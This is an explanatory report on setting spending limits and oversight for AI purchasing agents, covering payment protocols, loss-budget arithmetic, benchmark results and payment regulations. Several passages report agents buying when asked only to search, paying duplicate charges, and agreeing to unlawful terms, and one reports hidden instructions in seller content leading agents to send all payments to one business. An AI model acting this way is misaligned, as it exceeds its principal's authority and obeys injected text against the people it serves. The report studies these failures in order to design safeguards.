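AP2 is weakest when an agent tries to use one mandate for several purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells the shopping agent not to sign overlapping mandates and says wallet providers and payment companies "may" reject them, even though the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* partly addresses this by having deterministic code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. A firm should still ask its payment provider whether it rejects overlapping mandates, because the standard doesn't require it to.

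#### Wallet policies

Fireblocks, which runs digital-currency wallets for companies, keeps the signing keys away from the agent. The agent requests a payment, and Fireblocks signs it only if it meets the firm's rules. The rules can include a cap per payment, a cap per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients, and an amount above which a person must approve the payment. The agent's own software has no spending limit, so if a firm sets no rules, only the wallet's balance limits what the agent can spend.

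That balance is itself a useful limit, because an agent cannot spend more than its wallet contains, even if the rules are badly written. Fireblocks recommends a small balance with regular refills, since the payments are irreversible. But if the firm refills a $500 wallet every Monday, a faulty agent can lose $500 a week until someone notices, so a person should look at the payments before each refill.

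Rules enforced outside the agent also need protection from whoever can edit them. Fireblocks advises firms to require two approvers for every policy change, and *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, requires a biometric check to raise a budget. Lowering a limit in an emergency should probably be easier.

#### Walmart's Agent Profiles

Shops can also enforce limits. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles in October, and Meta's agent Muse began shopping there in late November. Each agent gets its own profile within the customer's account. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, the customer can approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can disable the agent at any time.

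Muse connects through Walmart's Agent Gateway, which is still an invitation-only beta. etailment's *Walmart* (2026) reports that agents can complete purchases there within the customer's limits, though Walmart may ask for extra approval. Outside the gateway, a person must approve every agent purchase. The agent cannot add or change a payment method, and customers keep their usual right to return purchases.

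Digiday's description of the limit could mean either a cap on each order or a running total. A customer should find out which it is before setting a $100 limit, because a cap on each order would allow ten $90 orders. The profile covers only Walmart, so the same agent could spend more at another shop.

### When several agents share the money

Separate profiles make it easy to see which agent bought what, but each has its own limit. A customer who gives three assistants $100 each has authorised $300 unless Walmart also limits their combined spending. Limits can add up in the same way when a firm divides its purchasing between several agents, or when one agent hands work to another.

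*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10, two agents can each confirm that spending 6 stays within the budget, and together spend 12. More careful checking by each agent won't help, because neither has the total of what both are spending.

The firm can solve this with a shared counter, but the counter has to check and record a payment in a single step. Suppose four agents share a $1,000 cap and have spent $700 when two of them each request a $200 payment at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $900, and the agents end up spending $1,100. A safe counter works like this:

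1. It locks the total, so that no other request can use it.
2. It adds the first $200 and finds that $900 is within the cap.
3. It reserves the $200 and unlocks the total.
4. It adds the second $200 to the new total, gets $1,100, and refuses the payment.
5. If the first payment fails, it releases the reservation.

Khan tested this with agents that shared a computing budget. Without a lock, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and with a properly locked counter, they never did.

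The other solution is to divide the money beforehand. If each of the four agents gets $250, they don't need a shared counter, which helps when they pay through different banks or shops. But none of them can buy a $300 chair, even if the others have spent nothing. A shared counter is usually better for a firm that can send every payment through one system.

Dividing an allowance also needs care when agents delegate. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, whatever one agent gives another is deducted from the giver's allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version.

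*AIP* (2026) is a protocol that lets agents prove they have permission to act. When an agent delegates, the signed permission it issues sets a spending ceiling but doesn't keep a running balance. An agent that issues ten permissions for 50 cents each has authorised $5, so whoever runs the system has to track the total.

### Staying within the limit but exceeding the authority

PYMNTS described an unapproved switch to a cheaper supplier, which even a complete set of spending limits would not stop. A category rule would not stop it either, because both suppliers sell the same thing. A general list of approved suppliers would stop it only if the new supplier was not on the list.

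The firm can stop the switch by tying the money to the purchase it approved. An AP2 mandate can name a single payee, and some issuers can lock a virtual card to one vendor. But the agent then has to ask before it takes a better offer. That is worth the trouble for a software contract whose security terms a lawyer has read, but the firm may prefer to let the agent choose among several approved sellers when it buys printer paper.

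An agent can also exceed its authority by buying something when the user only asked it to search. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as searching for at most 15 minutes, buying nothing, and not passing authority to another agent. The shop would check these limits at checkout.

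Thoughtworks makes a broader version of the objection, that ten permitted purchases may leave a firm dependent on one supplier or bound by overlapping contracts even if none was wrong by itself. A firm can measure some of this, and could require a review when, for example, one supplier's share of spending passes 40% or a contract lasts more than a year. Thoughtworks recommends extra checks for new suppliers, sensitive data and unusual changes in buying patterns.

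Some judgments, such as whether a permitted seller is also appropriate, are difficult to turn into a rule. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) separates these from hard limits, which belong as close to the wallet as possible, and suggests sending the harder cases to a person.

A spending cap does not protect a firm against poor product quality, since a suspiciously cheap product can fall well under the cap. In a test reported in Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, nine AI models shopped from product lists that included an obvious fake deal, with perfect reviews and a price at most a quarter of the usual one. They bought it 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed elsewhere. If the firm knows exactly which product it wants, it can name that product in the mandate. For an open-ended request, it has to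 rely on someone checking the choice or on being able to return the product.

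## Setting the first limits without data

A firm that wants to limit how much a new purchasing agent can spend without confirmation has no record of the agent's work on which to base the limit. It can work back from the amount it can afford to lose, copy the limit of an employee who does similar work, look at what people bought in the past, or estimate how often the agent will make mistakes. These methods can give very different limits for the same agent.

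### Working back from a loss budget

A loss budget is the amount the principal is prepared to lose in a stated period. Suppose the firm in the running example is prepared to lose $1,000 in a quarter. If the agent gains the firm 5% of what it spends, like the sound agent in the two-month model, it would gain that much in about three and a half weeks.

The firm then works out how long a fault could run. Someone looks through the agent's purchases every working morning, so a fault that starts just after Friday's check can run until Monday's, or three days. The firm's exposure is the daily limit on unconfirmed spending, times those three days, times the share of the money it can't get back. Turned round, this gives

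daily limit = loss budget / (longest gap between checks in days × share the firm can't get back)

With a new agent, it is safest to assume that the firm gets nothing back. The share is then 1 and the limit is $1,000 / 3, or about $330 a day. The agent's $40 purchases total $240 on an average working day, which is within the limit. Adding one $200 chair would exceed it, so the firm refers chair and laptop purchases to a person.

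The limit depends heavily on when someone checks:

| When someone checks | Longest a fault can run | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning, including weekends | 1 day | $1,000 |
| Working mornings | 3 days | $333 |
| Working mornings, with a public holiday on Monday | 4 days | $250 |
| Monday mornings only | 7 days | $143 |

A limit of $1,000 would usually cover the chairs too, because small and medium purchases together average $560 a working day. A quick check on Saturdays and Sundays would therefore spare the firm about eight requests a week. Blocking all purchases from Friday evening until Monday's check would do the same without anyone working at the weekend.

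The $330 limit allows eight small purchases a day, and the agent makes six on average. If the number varies at random around six (a Poisson distribution), the agent will make nine or more on about 15% of days. Sending the extra purchases to a person adds one or two requests a week, which the firm can probably tolerate.

A fixed daily limit has to be low enough to cover the weekend gap between checks, even though most gaps last only a day. The firm could instead limit spending since the last check to $1,000, for example with a prepaid balance that someone refills only after looking through the purchases. The agent could then spend up to $1,000 on a weekday without increasing the most the firm could lose between checks. But if the person overlooks a fault on Monday and refills the balance, the agent can lose another $1,000 by Tuesday, compared with another $330 under a daily limit.

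The main advantage of a loss budget is that the firm can set it without knowing anything about the agent, using only its own checking schedule and the amount it chooses to risk. The limit is therefore the same for an agent that fails once in 20 purchases as for one that fails once in 20,000. The calculation assumes that whoever does the morning check will recognise a bad purchase. A firm that runs five agents on the same model should divide the $1,000 between them, because one fault could affect all five at once.

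### A first limit on quantities

Suppose the largest genuine order in the firm's records is for 24 units. A cap of twice that, 48, allows every past order but blocks one where a typing error turns 24 into 240. Doubling also leaves room for orders to grow. Even if buying patterns stay the same, the firm should expect about one order in the coming year to be larger than any in the past year.

However, a single cap for all products stops a tenfold error only on orders of five units or more. An order for 40 cables instead of four would still pass, as would an order for ten laptops instead of one. So the firm should set a cap for each kind of product. If it has never bought more than one laptop at a time, a cap of two would stop the order for ten.

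A firm without past orders can base its first limit on its storage space. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in its office, and Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions. According to them, the inventory could hold about 30 of each product, and the agent was not to order "excessively larger" amounts. Storage capacity is a sensible basis for the number, but this limit existed only in the prompt, and the agent had to decide what "excessively" meant.

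Andon Labs, the company that ran the shop with Anthropic, later let an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Andon Labs thinks this probably happened because earlier orders no longer fitted into the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If so, each order might look reasonable by itself, so a firm would need to cap units per month as well as per order.

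Agents also order things the business doesn't need, even without a typing or memory error. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. A cap based on past orders wouldn't have helped much, because the café probably needed almost no eggs. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that another of Andon Labs' agents, at a shop in San Francisco, often reordered products that weren't selling. A rule that blocks reorders until stock runs low would prevent this more reliably than a quantity limit.

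### Borrowing a limit from people

The clerk in the earlier example could commit the firm to $1,000. Giving the agent the same limit is easy to explain to managers and auditors, and somebody has presumably already considered whether $1,000 is reasonable.

But the limit depends on the clerk's slow pace and common sense. A clerk who places eight orders a day could spend $8,000, about 24 times the limit from the loss budget. Firms accept this risk because a clerk would question buying eight expensive printers. An agent with the same limit could place 100 orders in an hour and spend $100,000. A firm that gives an agent a person's limit per purchase should therefore add a daily limit, which it has to set by another method. Limits that regulators wrote for people have the same weakness.

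The firm could also set the confirmation threshold at a percentile of its past purchases. In the running example, 95% of purchases cost $200 or less, so a threshold at the 95th percentile would be $200. The firm would then know in advance how much work the reviewer will have, since 5% of 40 purchases a week is two requests.

A percentile measures how common a price is, not how much harm a mistake would do. Moving from the 95th to the 96th percentile here raises the threshold from $200 to $1,500 and unconfirmed spending from $2,800 to $5,800 a week. Most firms' prices are more evenly spread, but a small change in the percentile can still matter a lot. The method also assumes that the agent will buy the same mix of things as people did.

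### Estimating an error rate

The remaining method is the only one that depends on how good the agent is. The average loss is

number of unconfirmed purchases × error rate × loss per error

If the agent makes 30 unconfirmed $40 purchases a week and the firm loses the full price of 2% of them, it loses $24 a week, or $312 a quarter, well within the $1,000 loss budget. But an average is a poor guide to losses from a retry loop, which could produce dozens of errors in one morning.

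A new agent's error rate is hard to know. In statistics, a prior describes what someone believes before seeing any data. A firm that wants to be neutral might use a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The average of those rates is 50%, so the firm would expect 20 of the agent's first 40 purchases to fail. It would also have to treat 40 failures as just as likely as none. If the firm were equally neutral about whether a new agent has a flaw, it would put the chance at 50%. In the two-month model, it would then never try a new agent, even with a small first limit, because the break-even point is 47.8%.

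Other priors that look neutral give different answers. Suppose the firm considers an error rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on up to 100%. The expected error rate is then about 11%. If the scale starts at 1 in a million, it falls to about 7%. The firm has no data on the agent in either case, so the result comes entirely from the choice of scale. Data from real purchases would soon outweigh any of these priors, but the firm has to set its first limit before the agent has bought anything.

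#### A trial in which people buy

The firm can first get some evidence by letting the agent propose purchases while people do the buying. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a framework in which an agent at first only observes, then drafts work that a supervisor reviews in full. The share of drafts the supervisor has to correct estimates the agent's error rate.

A four-week trial of the purchasing agent would produce 160 proposals. If people corrected four of them, the correction rate would be 2.5%. At three minutes per proposal, the reviews would take two hours a week. Only eight of the proposals would be for laptops, so the firm would learn much less about the purchases that could cost it the most.

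A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja suggest testing for this with planted errors. For example, a firm could add an order for 400 staplers to the queue and check whether the reviewer objects.

A trial may also miss faults that appear only when the agent pays. If a person places every order, for example, the firm cannot see whether the agent would retry a payment 40 times. The firm could find such faults by letting the agent complete small purchases itself after a person approves each one.

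Anthropic's office shop worked roughly like such a trial. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent had no way to pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Some purchases were still bad. Anthropic reported that the steepest fall in the shop's value in the first phase came from buying many metal cubes, which the agent then sold for less than they had cost. The people involved presumably had little reason to stop the purchase, since they were running an experiment. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

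The agent could still make promises that involved no immediate payment. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A firm running a trial should therefore review the agent's messages to suppliers as well as its orders.

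#### Comparing the results

For the firm in the running example, the four methods give these first settings:

| Method | First setting | Requests to a person each week | Most unconfirmed spending between Friday's check and Monday's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss budget | $100 per purchase and $330 a day | About 12 | $990 |
| Clerk's limit | $1,000 per purchase | 2 | No limit |
| 95th percentile | $200 per purchase | 2 | No limit |
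| Trial | $0 | 40 | $0 |

Neither the clerk's limit nor the percentile stops an agent that keeps buying, though both produce few requests. A firm can reasonably start with a trial of a few weeks and then set the daily limit from the loss budget. Past purchases can still help predict how many requests that limit will produce. If the reviewer can't handle that many, the firm can check purchases more often or accept a larger possible loss.

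### What tests of buying agents have found

Researchers have tested buying agents in simulated shops and, less often, with real money. The best recent models handle payments well, but models differ widely.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets in a digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat. Each model attempted each of 80 payment tasks once. Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed, and 119 of those involved a payment or budget error. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36.

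Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet still passed every task that tested whether agents could buy what they needed on a tight budget, so an agent that keeps to its budget can still pay twice for the same thing.

Two other tests from 2026 examined whether agents buy the right things. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each in two modes, on 291 tasks that required several matching products, such as the parts for a computer or the food for a group meal. The best, GPT-5.5 with extended thinking, fully succeeded in 61.2% of tasks. Success required the best combination of coupons and a clear explanation as well as suitable products, so many of the failures would not have cost a buyer much.

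Between 54% and 87% of the baskets met the budget, depending on the model and mode. Not all of the failures were overspending, because some tasks set a target range and an agent could also fail by spending too little. A spending cap would not prevent underspending.

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports 100 shopping trials for each of eight models that anyone can download. Depending on the model, the cart was exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. Qwen3.5-35B achieved the shopper's goal most often, in 66% of trials, but its cart was exactly right in only 49%, partly because it tended to buy too much. A firm that checks only whether the needed item arrived would miss the extra purchases.

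#### Choosing between offers

An agent can also waste money by choosing a poor offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer might want a particular meal at a restaurant with parking. The customers' agents searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid.

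All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. When the number of businesses in the search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some businesses used fake awards or hidden instructions to attract agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the business that used them. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions.

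*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested only how agents choose a product. The agents saw a page with eight products in two rows and had to pick one. In one test, the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 63.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 9.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.0%. The newer models almost always obeyed an explicit budget.

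Claude Sonnet 4 was also about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect. A spending limit does not influence such choices, but a firm can require the agent to collect several quotes before it buys anything expensive.

#### Trading with real money

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent trade their belongings with colleagues, and the company gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without needing anyone's approval. Most participants were satisfied. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, but a person's spending limit doesn't have to guard against mistakes like that.

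Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which it randomly gave each person a stronger or a weaker model. As a buyer, the stronger model paid an average of $2.45 less for the same item, in a market where the mean price was about $20. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals.

The loss budget calculation misses small overpayments that go unnoticed. If the purchasing agent overpaid by 12% on its $40 purchases, the firm would lose about $144 a week and pass $1,000 in seven weeks, even if every purchase looked normal at the morning check. The agent has less room to overpay at shops with fixed prices than when haggling over second-hand goods, but the firm should still occasionally compare a sample of the agent's prices with other sellers'.

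### Applying test results to one firm

None of these percentages is the error rate of the firm's own agent. Test designers include traps on purpose, so agents run into them far more often than they would in an ordinary week of buying cables and chairs. What may carry over is how an agent behaves once it meets a particular problem. The firm can combine that with its own records:

error rate = how often the problem comes up × how often the agent mishandles it

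Suppose the firm's suppliers ask for a second payment on one purchase in 200. At 40 purchases a week, an agent that always pays again, as Sonnet did in the test, would make one duplicate payment every five weeks, while an agent that always refuses would make none. The firm can add up such estimates for the problems it knows about, but the total will omit any problem that appears in neither the test nor the firm's records.

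Even a very good test result leaves a wide range of possible pass rates. Chen and colleagues put the true pass rate of a model that passed 79 of 80 tasks between 93% and almost 100%. If the firm's 40 weekly purchases were as hard as the test tasks, there could be anywhere from almost no failures to nearly three a week.

What a test counts as a failure also matters. In one task, a seller asked two agents to pay again for a document. Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed. Opus refused, bought the same document from another seller for a full cent, and passed. The scoring makes sense because paying the same bill twice is a bad habit that could become expensive. But the agent that failed had spent less, so a firm can't convert such a failure rate into dollars.

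Results can also go out of date when the model changes. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one. Some products gained or lost around 25 percentage points of market share, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much the same in late September 2025 as in early August. A firm should look for results from the exact version it plans to use.

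Chen and colleagues recommend basing a model's spending authority on its measured performance and checking receipts and prices before each payment. Their results give good reason to prefer some models for work that involves paying suppliers, but they don't help much in choosing between a $300 limit and a $500 one, because the test budgets were only a few cents. The company behind the test also runs the gateway used to test the models. The most useful result for the firm is probably the list of common failures, because it shows which safeguards to add.

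AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* is more cautious about tests. It recommends starting every new agent in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list information, whatever its test results. That makes sense for the first days, when nobody knows whether the agent can read the firm's supplier list. But an agent that can't propose purchases gives the firm little evidence of how it buys, so the firm should move to a trial quickly.

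### Round numbers and written reasons

Dividing the $1,000 loss budget by three gives a daily limit of $333.33, which is too precise. If the managers could just as easily have chosen a budget of $500 or $2,000, the limit could be anywhere from about $170 to $670. Rounding to $330 or $300 better reflects that uncertainty.

AWS's scheme shows how a formula can make a judgement look like a measurement. It scores agents from 0 to 100 on their last 50 actions, using five measures with weights such as 25% for accuracy and 15% for efficiency. The tiers end at 40, 70, 90 and 100. AWS offers these weights and boundaries as a starting template and doesn't derive them from data. If the score were a plain success rate, one action would change it by two points, which is more than the gap between 70 and 71. Yet an agent scoring 71 can take high-risk actions that would need a person's approval in the tier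 below.

The firm can find out which numbers matter by changing them and seeing what happens. In the running example, any confirmation threshold from $40 to $199 sends the same purchases to a person, so there is no point arguing over $100 or $120. Checking at weekends, however, triples the daily limit.

Because the first limit is a judgement, the firm should write down how it arrived at the number. A short note is enough:

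- **Limits:** $100 per purchase and $330 a day without confirmation
- **Reasons:** a loss budget of $1,000 a quarter, up to three days between checks, and no money back
- **Least certain assumption:** the person who does the morning check will notice a bad purchase
- **Owner:** the head of purchasing
- **Review:** after four weeks, or immediately if the model, suppliers or checking schedule changes

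A new manager can see from the note that the limit is $330 a day because nobody checks between Friday and Monday, and that it could rise to $1,000 as soon as someone checks at weekends. Without that explanation, the manager might keep the $330 limit for years.

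## What payment and procurement rules already set

Regulators and payment networks have also had to set spending limits with little data, and several have since changed them. Their rules can restrict an agent's spending regardless of what its principal prefers. A principal can also compare its own limits with these rules, although lawmakers wrote most of them for people.

### Limits copied from human delegates

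India has payment limits that apply specifically to software acting on someone's behalf. They cover the Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, which NPCI operates. UPI is the world's largest retail fast-payment system by number of transactions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). In October 2025 NPCI issued a circular that lets account holders link devices and software, including AI agents, which can then pay without asking each time. The law firm Khaitan & Co lists the limits for each linked device or program:

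- ₹5,000 (about $50) per payment
- ₹15,000 (about $160) per month
- ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours

NPCI had set the same three numbers for human delegates a year earlier, in *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024). It let account holders share access with people they trust, mainly to help those who still depend on cash because they don't manage money through an account of their own. An allowance of ₹15,000 a month is plausible for a relative's shopping, but it isn't specific to AI agents. The rule adds a monthly total to the clerk's limit, so an agent can make only three payments of the maximum size in a month, however fast it buys.

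The 2024 circular allows two kinds of delegation. With full delegation, the delegate can pay up to ₹5,000 alone and the system refuses anything larger, so the confirmation threshold and the cap are both ₹5,000. With partial delegation, the account holder completes every payment with a PIN, so the threshold is zero. The ordinary UPI limits apply, so the cap is much higher than under full delegation.

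The first-day limit depends on how new the link is and has little to do with the delegate's track record, since it ends after 24 hours even if the delegate has bought nothing. It also applies to partial delegation, where the account holder already approves every payment, so NPCI was presumably worried about more than the delegate's judgement. The limit gives people a day to notice a link that a fraudster set up or talked them into.

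Linked software can pay only merchants in India, and an account holder can link up to five devices or programs. Five programs at their spending limits could together spend ₹75,000 a month. A link ends automatically after six months without use, according to Dubey in *UPI on Internet of Things*. A firm could easily copy that rule for its own agents to end permissions that people no longer need and tend to forget.

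Khaitan & Co report that NPCI would also give only a small group of users access to the scheme's software features at first, and would announce a wider release after testing. A firm could similarly give a new agent a normal limit in one department before extending that limit to the others.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, now proposes a first-day limit for digital payments more generally. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) describes draft rules under which banks would cap total transfers in the first 24 hours after a customer activates a new payment channel, and could then raise the cap gradually. Customers could not change the cap during those 24 hours, so neither could a thief who had just activated the channel. The RBI is taking comments until December 14.

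The draft would also let customers name a trusted person who must approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person didn't answer within an hour, the bank would reject the transfer. The rule wouldn't cover purchases from merchants or payments through UPI, so it would rarely affect a shopping agent, but it is a clear example of a confirmation rule that treats silence as a refusal.

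### India's Unified Agent Protocol

NPCI is also developing a separate system for AI agents, the Unified Agent Protocol (called the Unified Agentic Protocol in some reports). It would register and verify agents and check what each is permitted to do. Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* that the protocol would build on the delegation scheme and on Reserve Pay, which lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Banks currently limit the amount set aside to about $105 for up to 90 days, though NPCI may change this for agents. Under the delegation limits, an agent could spend more than four times as much in the same period.

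NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on September 10, 2026. Late the evening before, it told the industry that the launch would have to wait for the RBI's approval, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The reported concerns are user protection, liability when an agent goes wrong, and governance standards, not the size of the payments. A low cap limits each loss but doesn't determine who has to pay for it.

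Later in September, NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, said the organization would cautiously introduce agentic payments within the next few months, according to NDTV Profit's *UPI Volumes To Remain Unaffected; 10% Merchants May Pass On Costs* (2026). NPCI was still building the protocol on November 24, when *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026) described a private alternative. Users load money into Cashfree's prepaid wallet and set a budget and rules for their agent, which never sees their bank details. For now, the agent can only pay bills.

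### Small payments without a check

The European Union's rule on strong customer authentication usually requires people to prove their identity in two ways when they pay electronically, for example with a password and a phone. An agent has no fingerprint, so exemptions from the rule affect how much it can buy while its owner is away.

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, lets a payment provider skip the authentication check for online payments of up to €30. Earlier payments since the last check must total no more than €100, or there must have been no more than five of them. Because both conditions count only earlier payments, a literal reading allows up to €130 between checks under the total, or six payments worth up to €180 under the count.

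This exemption would not help the firm in the running example. Even its cheapest purchases, at $40, are over the limit if a euro is worth about a dollar. The firm could still copy the counter that resets to zero after each check, but with larger amounts.

The same chapter lets a provider skip the check for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. The customer authenticates when creating or changing the list, or when setting up the series. A firm could similarly have a person approve each supplier once. But the exemption for approved payees has no maximum amount, so a firm using only this rule would not check an order for ten laptops from an approved supplier.

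Providers can also skip authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems that consumers can't use, if regulators are satisfied that these are at least as secure. A firm's agent might therefore face very different limits from a consumer's agent buying the same thing.

#### When the regulator removes the number

British contactless cards had a limit of £10 per payment when they were introduced in 2007. The limit rose in steps to £30 in 2015, £45 in 2020 and £100 in 2021. Under the £100 limit, customers had to enter a PIN after contactless payments totalling £300 or after five in a row, depending on which their bank counted.

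Since March 19, 2026, banks and other payment firms with strong fraud controls have been able to choose their own limits. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that they can judge a payment's risk from its amount, the total or number of payments since the last check, the customer's usual spending, or the location. They should also watch their fraud rate, because a significant rise could mean they are exempting payments that aren't low-risk.

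The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, expected most of them to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, according to its *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*. The FCA also encourages firms to let customers set lower limits or turn contactless payments off. It cites Barclays research in which almost 95% of eligible card payments in shops were contactless in 2024, so paying under the exemption had become normal.

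The FCA can let banks set their own limits partly because banks must reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, such as those a thief makes with a stolen card. A bank that sets its limit too high pays for much of the resulting fraud. The company that supplies a shopping agent may not have the same incentive, since the agent's user often bears the loss.

### An exemption that depends on a record

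The EU has a further exemption for larger online payments, which a provider can use only if its fraud rate is low enough. The annex to the technical standards sets three bands:

| Largest payment without authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent or unauthorised online payments over 90 days, divided by the value of all online payments of the same type. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in that time, and €80,000 of it is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.08%, so it can skip authentication for payments of up to €100. It would have to reduce fraud to €60,000 to raise that limit to €250, and to €10,000 to raise it to €500.

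The calculation includes both authenticated and exempt payments, and it counts fraud in full even if the provider later recovers the money. The rule about recovered money is also useful for a firm that records its agent's mistakes, because ordering the wrong chair is an error even if the supplier takes the chair back.

Even when the record is good, the provider must check a payment in real time for warning signs before exempting it. These include abnormal spending, an unusual device, malware, and an abnormal location. An agent that pays from a data centre at three in the morning might trigger several of these warnings, so its user may have to authenticate more often than the amounts alone would suggest.

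A provider can lose the exemption as follows:

1. If its fraud rate exceeds the maximum for a band, it immediately tells the regulator and explains how it will bring the rate down.
2. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, it stops using the exemption in that band.
3. After one quarter at or below the maximum, it can start again, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

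A provider can lose the €500 band and keep the €100 one. It loses a band after two bad quarters and regains it after one good quarter. That delay may be acceptable for a bank that screens every payment in the meantime, but a firm shouldn't wait six months to restrict a faulty purchasing agent.

The percentages don't suit a single agent either. The agent in the running example spends about $75,000 in 90 days, and the highest maximum, 0.13%, is $97 of that. One bad $200 chair would put the agent over the maximum for every band. One bad $40 purchase would keep it under the maximum for the €250 band but not for the €500 band, which is about $7. A large provider averages its rate over many customers, so one bad purchase hardly changes it.

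A customer who has just opened an account can benefit from the exemption because the provider has a good record with other customers. This resembles giving a new agent a higher limit because the vendor's other customers have had few problems. The EU rules partly correct for this reliance on other customers' records by also requiring the provider to consider each customer's own spending patterns.

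#### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee backed it 45 to 2, and the full Parliament should vote around December 14, 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of it would apply from late 2028 or early 2029.

The EU's Payment Services Regulation (PSR) keeps strong customer authentication and explains in more detail how the exemptions for small payments, trusted payees and low-risk payments should work, according to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*. The fraud rates and euro amounts in those exemptions could still change. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect new technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, 12 months after the regulation enters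 into force.

Providers will also have to offer spending limits and ways to block payments, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. Those controls could help someone who uses an AI agent, because the provider would enforce them rather than the agent's own software.

### How the numbers have risen

In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 let government officials make purchases of up to $2,500 without getting competitive quotes. Rijo reports that a rule published in August 2025 raised this micro-purchase threshold to $15,000. The same rule raised the limit for simplified purchasing procedures, which was originally $100,000.

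The Reserve Bank of India also raised the maximum payment and balance for UPI Lite, a wallet for small purchases, in its *Amendment to Framework for Facilitating Small Value Digital Payments in Offline Mode*.

| Limit | Earlier value | Later value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK contactless payment | £10 | £100 | 10 times |
| US micro-purchase | $2,500 | $15,000 | 6 times |
| US simplified purchase | $100,000 | $350,000 | 3.5 times |
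| UPI Lite balance | ₹2,000 | ₹5,000 | 2.5 times |
| UPI Lite payment | ₹500 | ₹1,000 | 2 times |

Inflation explains only part of these increases. US consumer prices have a little more than doubled since 1994, which would have taken the micro-purchase threshold to about $5,500, but Congress raised it much further. All five limits went up, but they belong to schemes that survived, so the increases don't prove that cautious first limits are usually too low. A payment scheme with heavy fraud might have closed before anyone adjusted its limits.

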